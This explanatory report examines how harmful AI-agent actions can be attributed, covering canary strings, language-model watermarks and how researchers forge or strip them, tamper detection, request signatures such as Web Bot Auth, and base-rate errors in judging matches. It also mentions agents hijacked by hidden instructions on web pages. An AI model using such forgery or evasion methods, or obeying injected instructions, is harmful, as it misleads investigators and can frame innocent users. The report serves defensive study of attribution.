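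**Review before action.** Only this safeguard requires someone to consider other explanations for a genuine match. A reviewer at the vendor can see what the model wrote as well as what it read. In a scam case, the reviewer could compare the model's replies with the messages the victim received. If an innocent agent had only read the same page, its replies should not match those messages. This comparison is harder when the harm happened through tools the vendor cannot see, and it would not show whether the account holder or a thief was running the agent. The reviewer also has to do more than confirm that the canary was present, since that would only repeat the search.

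## Can text be made to carry another company's watermark?

Unlike a canary, which is planted in text that an agent reads, a watermark is in the text that the agent's model writes. A vendor can therefore test a scam message or an abusive post for its own watermark even if nobody planted anything beforehand. But researchers have repeatedly trained one model to write text that triggers the detector for another model's watermark.

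### Counting favoured tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The best-studied kind of watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, slightly raises the scores of some tokens before the model picks. The vendor's software selects these favoured tokens, a fraction γ of the vocabulary, by combining a secret key with the preceding token or tokens. The favoured list changes from one position to the next, so readers are unlikely to notice a pattern, and nobody without the key can look up which tokens are on it.

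The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the favoured list for each position and counts how many of the text's T tokens were on it. If the count is g, the detector computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The formula takes the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance and divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) follows the original proposal and treats a z above 4 as a match.

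Suppose that γ is 0.25 and an email has 200 tokens. A writer with no connection to the watermark would use about 50 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the email contains 80, z is (80 − 50) / 6.12, or 4.9, and the detector reports a match. By chance, z would exceed 4 in about one unrelated text in 32,000, so a vendor that tested a million such texts would expect about 30 false matches.

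Shorter texts need a larger share of favoured tokens to cross the threshold. A 200-token email needs 75, or 37.5%, while a 50-token message needs 25, or 50%. Text that leaves little choice of wording, such as a standard computer command, is also hard to watermark. An agent that deletes files may leave too little text to test.

### What a match leaves open

A high z-score makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the vendor's model wrote the text, because the detector only measures a pattern that another writer may have acquired. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that even a person could write watermarked text by following the algorithm by hand. They saw little harm in this if the aim is to catch students who cheat, since anyone who went to such trouble would be behaving suspiciously anyway. It matters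 much more if the aim is to blame a particular company.

The usual mathematical guarantee against false matches covers only text produced independently of the key. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider this too narrow, because people may now have had contact with watermarked models. A student who heavily rewrites a chatbot's answer may keep some of its pattern, and the guarantee does not protect that student. It also does not protect a vendor from someone who studies its output to imitate it.

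Misattribution can also start with text that the vendor's model really wrote. A useful watermark has to survive small edits, or anyone could remove it by changing a word. An attacker can therefore change the meaning of watermarked text without removing the watermark, which researchers call piggyback spoofing. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) gives the example of inserting hate speech into watermarked text. If a long security guide contains the sentence "Do not share your password", deleting "not" reverses the advice but barely changes the z-score.

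A vendor cannot assume that somebody else added the harmful part. *DualGuard* (2025) notes that models also produce harmful text themselves, for example when they invent facts or follow instructions an attacker has slipped into their input. The detector gives the same result whether the model produced the harmful part or somebody else added it.

*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to distinguish intact text from altered text by putting two signals into each token. One survives editing and the other breaks when someone makes a visible change. If both are present, the text is probably intact. If only the durable one remains, someone has probably altered it. In tests on two models and two sets of prompts, the method detected tampering more often than the alternatives evaluated. A "tampered"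 result would be a good reason not to hold the vendor responsible for every word, but it would not identify who made the change or show that it was malicious.

### Forgeries in the laboratory

Someone who edits a watermarked text has to start from something the vendor's model would produce, but a model that imitates the watermark can also produce text that the vendor's model would refuse to write. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with two open-weight models. Llama 2-Chat 7B, the model they imitated, gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions, while the imitator gave harmful answers to 71% of them, in text that carried traces of Llama's watermark.

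The median p-value of those harmful answers was 0.002. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong in text with no connection to the key, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged more than half of the answers as watermarked. A p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a z of about 2.9, so a stricter detector with the usual threshold of 4 would have missed at least half of them. The median answer was 593 tokens long, and the evidence was weaker in 200-token extracts, where the median p-value was 0.04.

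Gu and colleagues concluded that watermarks can help show that a language model wrote a text, but that nobody should use them to blame a specific model.

Later forgeries were often more convincing. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a new way to imitate watermarks. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, April 2026) introduced another and tested it alongside the DITTO method. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) included a small comparison of two older methods in a wider study of attacks on watermarks.

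| Study | Watermark | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Favoured tokens | Detector match | 70–99% |
| An and colleagues | SynthID | Detector match | 84–89% for creative writing, 6–13% for book reports |
| Huang and colleagues | Six designs | Match, with the meaning of a given text preserved | 29–62% |
| Li and colleagues | Favoured tokens, in four settings | Match, with acceptable text quality | 47–64% for one method, 0% for the other |

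An and colleagues imitated small Llama models. The detector flagged their forgeries of the favoured-token watermark about as often as genuine watermarked texts, of which it caught only 68–82%. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, instead chooses tokens through a series of contests whose results depend on the key. Forgeries of SynthID worked well in creative writing but failed in book reports, where the detector flagged them hardly more often than unwatermarked text.

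These percentages should be read with some caution. The detector used by An and colleagues was set to a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, yet it flagged between 6% and 15% of unwatermarked text from small models. Their paper also gives two figures, 93% and 76%, for what appears to be the same test of forged creative writing. When the imitator and the victim came from different model families, the success rate fell to 43–55%.

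The RLSpoofer study is closer to a real framing attempt, because a framer usually needs the forged text to contain specific content. The imitators had to rewrite a 500-token text, and a forgery counted only if it kept the original meaning. Huang and colleagues tested five small imitators against six watermarks, with 400 texts for each combination. The DITTO method succeeded less than 20% of the time in 23 of the 30 combinations. In one of its better results, the detector flagged 94.3% of the forgeries, but only 56.0% also preserved the meaning.

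Huang and colleagues' own method did better in most combinations. Its highest success rate was 62.0%, for forging one watermark. That figure may not be dependable, because a repeat with twice as much training data succeeded only 25.3% of the time.

In the MarkSec comparison, 98–100% of the texts produced by the more successful method triggered the detector, but an automatic grader rejected many of them as poor writing. The second method triggered it at most 1% of the time. An and colleagues had tested this second method and recorded success rates of 10–42%, so a failed forgery in one study is weak evidence that a watermark is safe. Li and colleagues produced only 100 texts for each method in each setting and did not try to forge any other watermark.

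In all these experiments, the researchers themselves added the watermarks to open-weight models. None of them tried to deceive a vendor's live detector, so the success rates don't measure how often somebody could forge a vendor's watermark. Forgery might be harder when a vendor keeps its settings secret, and easier for a more capable imitator. But the experiments do show that a watermark match does not prove where a text came from.

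### Telling a forgery from the original

Gloaguen and colleagues argue that forgery is less effective than these results suggest, because forged text contains evidence of what the imitator failed to learn. From a limited sample of the vendor's output, an imitator may have learned which tokens the key favours after common phrases, but it can only guess after rare ones. The vendor's software has the key, so it favours the right tokens after both. Favoured tokens should therefore be more concentrated in common phrases in a forgery than in the vendor's own text.

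The test checks for this difference in text that the ordinary detector has already flagged. The vendor uses its key to label each token as favoured or not. It then scores each position by how often the few surrounding tokens occur together in a large collection of web pages, which stands in for the forger's unknown sample, and calculates the correlation between the labels and the scores.

Genuine text can also show some correlation, because a common phrase often has only one natural continuation and a small bonus for other tokens will not change it. The vendor therefore gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text and has it write a new continuation. If the correlations in the two texts differ by more than chance would explain, the test reports a forgery.

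Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on text forged to look like the output of a watermarked Llama 2 model. They used two forgery methods, one developed by Gu and colleagues, and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. The results depended most on the length of the text, but also on the forgery method and the watermark's settings.

| Length of text | Forgeries detected |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
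| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

The test wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of genuine texts as forgeries at every length. It also kept to its intended false-alarm rate when people had edited the genuine text. Among published methods, it provides the best evidence that a vendor can sometimes disprove a false match.

But 3,000 tokens is more than 2,000 words of English, far longer than most scam messages. Gloaguen and colleagues reached that length by joining texts of 50 to 400 tokens. An investigator could join messages in the same way, but would first need good reason to think they all came from the same source. With a single text of 500 tokens, the test missed at least 38% of forgeries, so a negative result is weak evidence that the text is genuine.

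If the test wrongly flags genuine text as forged, the vendor can disown something its model wrote. The vendor would normally have to run the test itself, since it holds the key, and it has an interest in the result. If the result matters in a dispute, somebody independent should repeat the test.

The test is not mathematically guaranteed to detect a forgery. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that a forger who adapts to the watermark while learning it might avoid leaving the evidence the test depends on. The test also works only if the key stays secret, because text made with a stolen key is almost indistinguishable from the vendor's own. The researchers designed the test to detect models that imitate the watermark, not changes to genuine text.

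It is unclear how well the test detects newer forgeries. The DITTO, RLSpoofer and MarkSec studies do not include it in their main results, although Gloaguen and colleagues had already tested it on one of the two methods that MarkSec compares. DITTO probably leaves similar evidence, because it also relies most heavily on phrases it has seen often. The result for RLSpoofer is harder to predict. Its texts were 500 tokens long, and the test missed many of the older forgeries at that length.

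### Watermarks that resist forgery

A vendor can also make its watermark harder to learn by letting the favoured list depend on more of the preceding tokens, which gives an imitator many more combinations to learn. When the list depended on one preceding token, an imitator trained by Gu and colleagues produced 200-token texts with a median p-value of 0.0000008. When it depended on two, the median was 0.1, which is hardly evidence of a watermark. With five times as much training, a similar imitator's median fell from 0.1 to 0.012, so the change made forgery require more training but did not make it impossible.

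However, making the list depend on more preceding tokens also makes the genuine watermark easier to remove, because each changed token can affect the count at more positions. If the list depends on one preceding token, changing a token can affect two positions, its own and the next, while a list that depends on four raises that to five.

Other designs link the watermark to the meaning of the text, so that changing the meaning should weaken the watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* lists several and describes their aim as a better compromise between surviving edits and resisting forgery.

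*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The attacker may request as much watermarked text as is practical and test forgeries against the detector. A watermark is unforgeable if the only forgeries this attacker can get the detector to accept closely resemble text the watermarked model wrote. With such a watermark, the detector would reject new harmful text written by an imitating model.

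Earlier designs came close to this by using digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can create. The model writes a block of text, and the software signs it and hides the signature in the wording of the next block. A forger cannot sign a new block, but changing even one bit of a signed block makes verification fail. Song and Shahabi considered such designs incompatible with the robustness that a useful watermark needs.

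Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with one that tolerates small differences. The software computes a digest of the block, a short code that can show whether another block is nearly the same. It signs the digest and hides the digest and signature in the next block. The verifier recovers them, checks the signature and uses the digest to compare the text in question with the original block. The check tolerates a few substitutions but still rejects newly written text.

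This design proves that a watermark can have both properties, but so far only in theory. It tolerates substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which are common in ordinary editing. The model must also have enough freedom in choosing words to hide a signature, and each signature needs a block of text longer than itself. The version that anyone can verify tolerates a smaller share of changes than the version that needs a secret key. Gloaguen and colleagues observed in 2025 that such compromises had prevented vendors from adopting designs intended for attribution.

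An unforgeable watermark that tolerated small deletions would still be detected after someone deleted a "not", because the altered text would closely resemble the original. Lin and colleagues recognise that a text can be close to a model's output by their measure without the vendor deserving the blame. They therefore let the verifier reconstruct the original wording from the altered text, so that an investigator could see what the model wrote and what somebody changed.

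### From a vendor to an account

A strong match in a long text is good evidence that the text is somehow connected to the vendor's model. The model may have written the text, someone may have edited the model's output, or the text may come from another model trained on that output. If the forgery test finds nothing in several thousand tokens, imitation by one of the older methods is much less likely.

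The absence of a watermark proves less than its presence. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the software that adds one, and rewriting the text can make an existing watermark undetectable. In the MarkSec tests, a second language model rewrote passages that had a detectable SynthID watermark, and the detector no longer found it in 81–97% of cases.

A vendor's own records can show more reliably than a watermark whether a text came from that vendor. Song and Shahabi treat a complete log of every prompt and response as the true test, and a watermark as an attempt to get the same result without searching the log. They acknowledge that such a log is an ideal. A vendor that still has logs for the relevant period could search them when a watermark matches. If it found the text, it would also find the account that requested it, although someone else might have altered or published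 the text afterwards.

The watermark itself usually cannot identify that account. If the vendor uses one key, the favoured tokens are the same for every customer, so z does not show whether the text was generated for a romance scammer or a student revising an essay.

Some designs put a customer number into the text, which could identify an account. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that somebody could imitate such a watermark to incriminate a particular user. An unforgeable version would reduce that danger, but it would not protect a customer whose credentials had been stolen.

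## Can cryptographic signatures prevent framing?

A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular secret key signed a particular message. If only one party has the key, nobody else can forge that party's signature. But many framing risks for AI agents remain, because thieves take over accounts, platforms sign on behalf of millions of customers, and a hostile web page can redirect an agent that signs everything correctly.

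### A typed name and a signature

*GitHub Commit Autopsy*, a guide to what GitHub verifies, explains that committers can supply any author name, email address and date they choose. Its example is a commit that impersonates Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub shows his name, his picture and a link to his profile, but it finds the picture and link by looking up the email address, so they add no evidence beyond what the impostor typed. Websites have the same problem with the user-agent string, the client name that a browser or agent sends with each request.

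To make a digital signature, the signer first creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a short code, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code fits the message. Changing one character of the message makes the check fail. Cryptographers require that an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages of their choice still be unable to sign a new one.

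The API keys that customers use to call a model do not protect against framing in this way. The customer sends the key to the vendor with each call, so both of them know it, and a record of its use can't show which of them made the call. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, adds that anyone holding an API key can copy it indefinitely, and that the copies are cryptographically identical. A thief can copy a private key too, but its owner never has to send it to anyone.

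Someone still has to establish who owns the key behind a signature. GitHub's "Verified" badge confirms that a signature matches a key in GitHub's registry. According to *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, the badge does not show whether the key is still valid, has been stolen or belongs to the right person. A malicious commit that carried the badge in August 2026 had a genuine GitHub signature but a false author name.

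### Protection from a dishonest investigator

The canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues relies on the vendor's log being accurate. If a vendor employee added a false session to a customer's account, the customer would probably be unable to disprove it. Cryptographers call the missing protection non-frameability, a term defined precisely in work on group signatures.

In a group signature scheme, any member of a group can sign on its behalf. Outsiders can check that some member signed, but not which one. An official called the opener can identify the signer in a dispute. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) defines security for groups that new members can join over time, and requires the opener to back each identification with a proof that anyone can check.

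The definition of non-frameability uses a hypothetical game. The attacker controls the opener and the manager who admits members, and holds both their secret keys. The attacker may also corrupt other members and ask the intended victim to sign any number of messages. To win, the attacker must produce a message the victim never signed, a valid group signature on it, and a proof that names the victim and passes the public check. The scheme is non-frameable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

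The guarantee holds only if the victim keeps their private key secret and the public has the victim's real public key. It also doesn't protect a member who is tricked into signing a harmful message, because the signature is genuine.

A vendor could offer customers similar protection by having them sign every model call with a key that the vendor never sees. The vendor then couldn't invent a call, although it could still delete one that helped the customer's case. The customer would also find it harder to deny a call that a thief had made from the customer's own computer.

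Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced frameproof codes in the 1990s to prevent customers from framing each other. A publisher hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy of a work, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. Customers who compare their copies can find where they differ and mix the versions to make a new pattern. A frameproof code prevents any group of customers up to a chosen size from producing the pattern of someone outside the group.

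The simplest frameproof code marks each copy in one place where all the others are unmarked. Customers who collude to frame another customer would need to add that customer's mark, but their own copies are identical at that place, so comparing them does not reveal where it goes. The guarantee assumes that they cannot change marks they cannot find. It also assumes that the publisher is honest, since the publisher knows every pattern and could make anyone's copy. Frameproof codes are designed for copies of the same text, whereas a model normally writes different text for each customer. They would therefore work better for marking a document sent to several agents than for watermarking what the agents write.

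Message franking addresses false complaints about encrypted messages, which a platform cannot read. The sender's app attaches a sealed code that matches only that message. The platform uses its secret key to stamp the code with the sender, the recipient and the time. To report abuse, the recipient reveals the message and the information needed to open the seal, and the platform checks the seal and its own stamp.

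With message franking, the platform stamps each message, so a recipient cannot invent one and report it as the sender's, as they could with a fake screenshot. This depends on the platform being honest, because it could stamp a false record, and in the usual design nobody else can check the stamp. If an agent sent the message from a hijacked account, franking would correctly confirm that the message came from that account, but not who was using it.

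### How an agent signs a web request

Most work on signatures for agents concerns their visits to websites. The leading protocol, Web Bot Auth, applies a 2024 standard called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), which specifies how software can sign the requests it sends to a site. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working group draft in September 2026.

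The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google. The company running an agent publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs parts of each request and includes that address. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then log, limit or block that key address as it would a user-agent string. The draft forbids secrets shared between the agent and the website, partly because either side could then have produced the authentication code.

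In August 2025, Willison examined a request from ChatGPT's agent. Its user-agent string identified it as Chrome, but it also carried a signature and the address chatgpt.com. An impostor could have copied the address but could not have produced a valid signature for it.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at the address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless, that it had permission to act, or that the address belongs to the company a reader would assume. Anyone can register a similar-looking domain and publish keys there.

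Meunier and Major's draft also guards against framing by requiring websites to store each key together with the address that published it. A website that stored only the key could accept a request signed with one party's key and attribute it to another party whose address the request named. The party wrongly named could neither detect nor stop this.

### What the signature covers

An investigator also needs to know which parts of the request the agent signed. The draft requires the signature to cover either the site's name or the full address of the page. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who sees the request could reuse the signature to send any content to any page on that site until the signature expires. The recommended limit is 24 hours. The standard set of signed parts does not include the content of a message or form. An agent can add a digest of the content, but the draft does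 not require one.

Suppose a website accuses an AI company of posting abuse and produces a log entry with a valid signature. If the signature covers only the site's name, the entry is good evidence that the company's agent contacted the site, but not that the agent wrote the abuse, because the website could have attached the signature to different text. The request that Willison examined was better protected, because its signature also covered the page and the type of request and expired after an hour, but the signature did not cover any content.

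Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague worried that the signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which should stop someone reusing it on another connection. This would help against eavesdroppers and intermediaries, but not against a website that altered its own logs.

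### Adoption in 2026

Signing was rare at the start of the year. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check. Six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local networks.

Other large companies have since begun signing requests. Google published instructions for checking its signatures in May, but its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* warns that Google signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings. In October, a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed signed requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Meta had not announced the change, and Rijo reports that the signed requests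 were still relatively few. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check OpenAI's signatures for the websites they serve.

Some agents do not identify themselves. Between September and November, Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) tested the tools that AI services use to fetch web pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools identified themselves in the user-agent string, but xAI's presented itself as an ordinary browser. Its requests came from more than a thousand networks, and only 38 of 100 that the researchers checked by hand came from hosting companies. The researchers could recognise xAI's requests only because every web address they gave a service contained a tag for that service.

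### Valid signatures, wrong suspects

If someone steals a company's signing key, every request they sign will look like the company's own. The draft provides no way to cancel a key immediately. The company can remove it from the published list, but a website that has stored the old list will accept the key until its copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. An investigator should ask when the company discovered the theft and when each website last updated its copy, because a signature made between those times proves very little.

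A thief would usually not need the platform's signing key. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that end users generally direct the agents Cloudflare classes as signed, while the platform running the browser signs the requests. If someone breaks into a customer's ChatGPT account, OpenAI's signature on the resulting requests is genuine and correctly identifies the platform, but OpenAI's records of who was using the agent would point to the customer. The signature also may not show that a model was involved, because, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out, a conventional scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too.

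In November 2026, Cloudflare announced controls that include a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the agent's other users. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as part of a push for open standards that would let an agent prove whom it works for. Fewer innocent users should then suffer for one person's abuse, but a website still has to rely on someone else to match the ID to the right account, and a thief using a stolen account would get the victim's ID.

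Even a reliable user code might not identify everyone who read a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sometimes answered one user's question from a copy of a page they had fetched for another. The website receives one request, although the text may enter several users' sessions. Copies stayed in use for about 30 minutes to more than a day. A canary on such a page could therefore appear in an innocent user's session long after the only visit in the website's log.

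An agent that obeys a hidden instruction on a web page still signs its requests. Signed permissions could limit the damage. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) proposes that an agent carry evidence of what its user allowed, up to what amount and until when. The service would check that evidence and the operator's signature, apply its own limits, and send the user a receipt.

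If a hijacked agent tried to spend £5,000 when it had permission to spend only £100, the service would refuse, and the refusal would be evidence that something had gone wrong. But a £90 purchase that the user never wanted would pass every check. In that case, the receipt might be more useful than the signature, because it gives an innocent user an early chance to object.

Permissions are also harder to define when one agent starts another to do part of a task. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that engineers at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. An investigator may need to know which copy acted and who authorised it. Web Bot Auth leaves both authorisation and delegation to other standards.

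### When there is no signature

A missing signature does not show that a request came from a criminal or an impostor. Meunier and Major write that a website that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", who may be a person or a program. OpenAI tells website owners whose systems block its agent to check whether an intermediate server has removed the signature. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* lists ordinary reasons why software commits may be unsigned: the commit was written with an AI assistant, it was automated, or the developer never set up a key.

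The more consistently a company signs its agent's requests, the more strongly a missing signature suggests that a request made in its name came from an impostor. If the company signed 5% of requests, 95% of genuine ones would arrive unsigned, so a missing signature would hardly help a website distinguish the real agent from an impostor who never signs. If it signed 99%, only one genuine request in 100 would arrive unsigned, and a missing signature would be fairly strong evidence of an impostor. Consistent signing would therefore give a company some protection against people who misuse its name. Google and Meta do not yet sign consistently.

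Signing would not clear a company of requests that didn't use its name. An operator who expects trouble can choose an agent that signs nothing, and a company could leave requests unsigned when they are part of its own misconduct. Some agents also work inside the user's own browser, and Loosemore warns that a service may be unable to tell these agents from the user.

### Accountability and privacy

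Requiring every agent to identify itself and its user would help settle ordinary disputes, such as who must pay when an agent exceeds its budget. It would do less to prevent framing, because a thief who took over an account would be identified as the victim, and the website's operators would have more reason to believe that identification.

Identifying the person behind each agent could seriously harm their privacy. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions reveal far more than a list of airline websites would. If every service received the same identifier for that person, the services could combine what they knew. Flanagan argues that a website can recognise software as an agent without identifying its user,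 and can often check that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it.

Meunier and Major similarly advise that signing keys represent a company, a role or a program, because a key tied to one person would make that person easy to track. Identifying the platform seems sufficient for reading public pages. Evidence of what the user allowed is easier to justify for payments or changes to someone's account, and it need not go to any other website.

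Group signatures are a possible compromise. They would let a website check that an agent was acting for a registered customer without learning which one. After serious harm, a designated party called the opener could identify the customer, and even a dishonest opener could not fake proof that someone who had never signed was responsible for a signature. But the opener could also identify every other customer, so the scheme would need strict rules about who may request an identification and when. Web Bot Auth does not support anonymous authentication of this kind.

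## How much does a match prove if evidence can be planted?

Most investigators will have only a match that someone could have faked, such as a canary in a session or a watermark in a scam message. The chance that the matched account is responsible depends partly on how good the test is, but also on things the test does not measure, such as how many innocent accounts the vendor searched and how often people plant evidence.

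### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it, and people tend to overlook it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because in a population of a million, the test would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and about 10,000 healthy ones.

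Axelsson, writing about software that searches computer logs for intruders, imagined a small office whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught both and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 innocent events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm for one in 1,000, only 2% would be real.

The detection rate mattered much less than the false alarm rate. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them reduced the share of alarms that were real from 66% to 58%. Axelsson assumed the numbers of events and intrusions rather than measuring them, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate needs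 to be.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. In its simplest form, it uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the suspect is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect is innocent. For the medical test, the prior odds of illness are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101.

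*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) recommends that a forensic expert report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. A vendor's abuse team would usually have to estimate both itself.

### Accidental matches

Suppose a vendor searches 10,000 sessions for a canary, exactly one session belongs to the harmful agent, and nobody has planted anything. In the messaging test by Chocron and colleagues, one setting flagged 96.4% of marked conversations and 1.5% of unmarked ones. At those rates, the search would flag about 150 innocent sessions. The likelihood ratio is 0.964 / 0.015, or about 64, so a match raises the odds that a session belongs to the harmful agent from 1:9,999 to about 1:156, a probability of about 0.6%.

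The stricter setting flagged 79.0% of marked conversations and 0.20% of unmarked ones, a likelihood ratio of 395. About 20 innocent sessions now match, and the chance that a randomly picked match is the target rises to about 3.8%. But about one time in five, the search misses the target and every match is innocent.

The number of sessions searched matters as much as the quality of the test. The table shows the chance that a randomly picked match is the target, assuming the target is among the sessions searched.

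| Sessions searched | At 96.4% and 1.5% | At 79.0% and 0.20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.04% |

The vendor can do better than pick a match at random because it ranks them, and a session with every signal is a better suspect than one that barely reached the threshold. But the target may not be among the vendor's sessions. At the stricter setting, a vendor with no connection to the agent would still find about 20 matches in 10,000 sessions, so finding matches is weak evidence that the vendor hosted the agent.

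A match among 10,000 sessions is more likely right than wrong only if the false-positive rate is below about one in 10,000. Small tests cannot show a rate that low. Even if none of the 150 unmarked sessions in the cyber test had matched, the true rate could have been as high as 2%.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

In the search of 10,000 sessions, a matched account is over 99% likely to be innocent, even though the false-positive rate is only 1.5%. The false-positive rate is the probability that an innocent account matches. Treating it as the probability that a matched account is innocent, and so concluding that the account is 98.5% likely to be guilty, is the prosecutor's fallacy.

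People can make the same mistake with a likelihood ratio. Cuellar explains that they treat it as the posterior odds, which is correct only if guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand. Her example is based on a real murder case, with the details changed. The victim's jacket was missing the pull tab from one zip, and a year later police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. A shop worker had ordered five million such zips. Cuellar guessed that the state contained 100 times as many tabs of other kinds, which made the likelihood ratio 101.

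Cuellar's prior odds that the tab came from the jacket were 1 to 505 million, because there were 505 million other tabs in the state. The likelihood ratio of 101 raised those odds to only 1 to 5 million. A prosecutor might misread the ratio as meaning that the tab was 101 times more likely to have come from the jacket than from anywhere else. Cuellar's prior assumes that every tab in the state was equally likely to turn up in that backyard. If the police had other reasons to search there, the prior odds should be higher.

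Verbal labels for the strength of evidence can also mislead. European forensic institutes describe a likelihood ratio of 50 as "moderate" support and one of 500 as "moderately strong". The canary match, with a ratio of 395, would count as moderately strong on this scale, yet in a search of 10,000 sessions about 96% of such matches would involve innocent sessions.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, tested how well 541 American adults understood forensic match evidence. Participants read about an imaginary sexual assault case in which the defendant's DNA or shoeprint matched, then judged several statements about the match. Almost 64% accepted at least one of two statements that confused the probabilities in this way. Yet on average they rated their understanding at 6 out of 7.

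Only 26% of participants made the mistake when the expert used words instead of numbers. But participants who heard words were no more likely to convict when he called the evidence "very strong" than when he called it "moderate", so the words did not convey its strength well. The participants were members of the public, and trained reviewers at a vendor might do better.

Nearly half of the participants made the opposite mistake, agreeing that the match had little value because many other people could have matched. In the search of 10,000 sessions, the stricter test leaves about 20 candidates, which is very useful to an investigator even though nearly all of them are innocent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for companies whose software flags suspicious users, where acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring them all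 makes the software useless.

### Planted matches

A vendor can almost eliminate accidental matches by searching for a long random string, so the likelihood ratio between guilt and coincidence is enormous. But if somebody planted the string in an innocent account's session, the search would find it just as reliably as in a guilty one, so the likelihood ratio between guilt and framing is 1.

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose a vendor suspends 1,000 accounts because such a string appeared in their sessions, and somebody had planted the string in 1 in 50 of those accounts' sessions. The vendor has then suspended about 20 innocent accounts, and using a string twice as long would not have prevented any of those 20 suspensions.

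Thompson and Newman include framing in their formula for the likelihood ratio of a forensic match. They assume that a guilty person always matches, and that an innocent person can match through framing, coincidence or a laboratory error:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [F + C(1 − F) + E(1 − C)(1 − F)]

However good the test is, the likelihood ratio for a match can't exceed 1/F, where F is the probability that somebody frames a given innocent person. Suppose that F is 1 in 1,000 and that E, the probability that the laboratory wrongly reports a match, is zero. If C, the probability of a coincidental match, is one in a million, the likelihood ratio is 999. Reducing C to one in a trillion raises the ratio only to 1,000.

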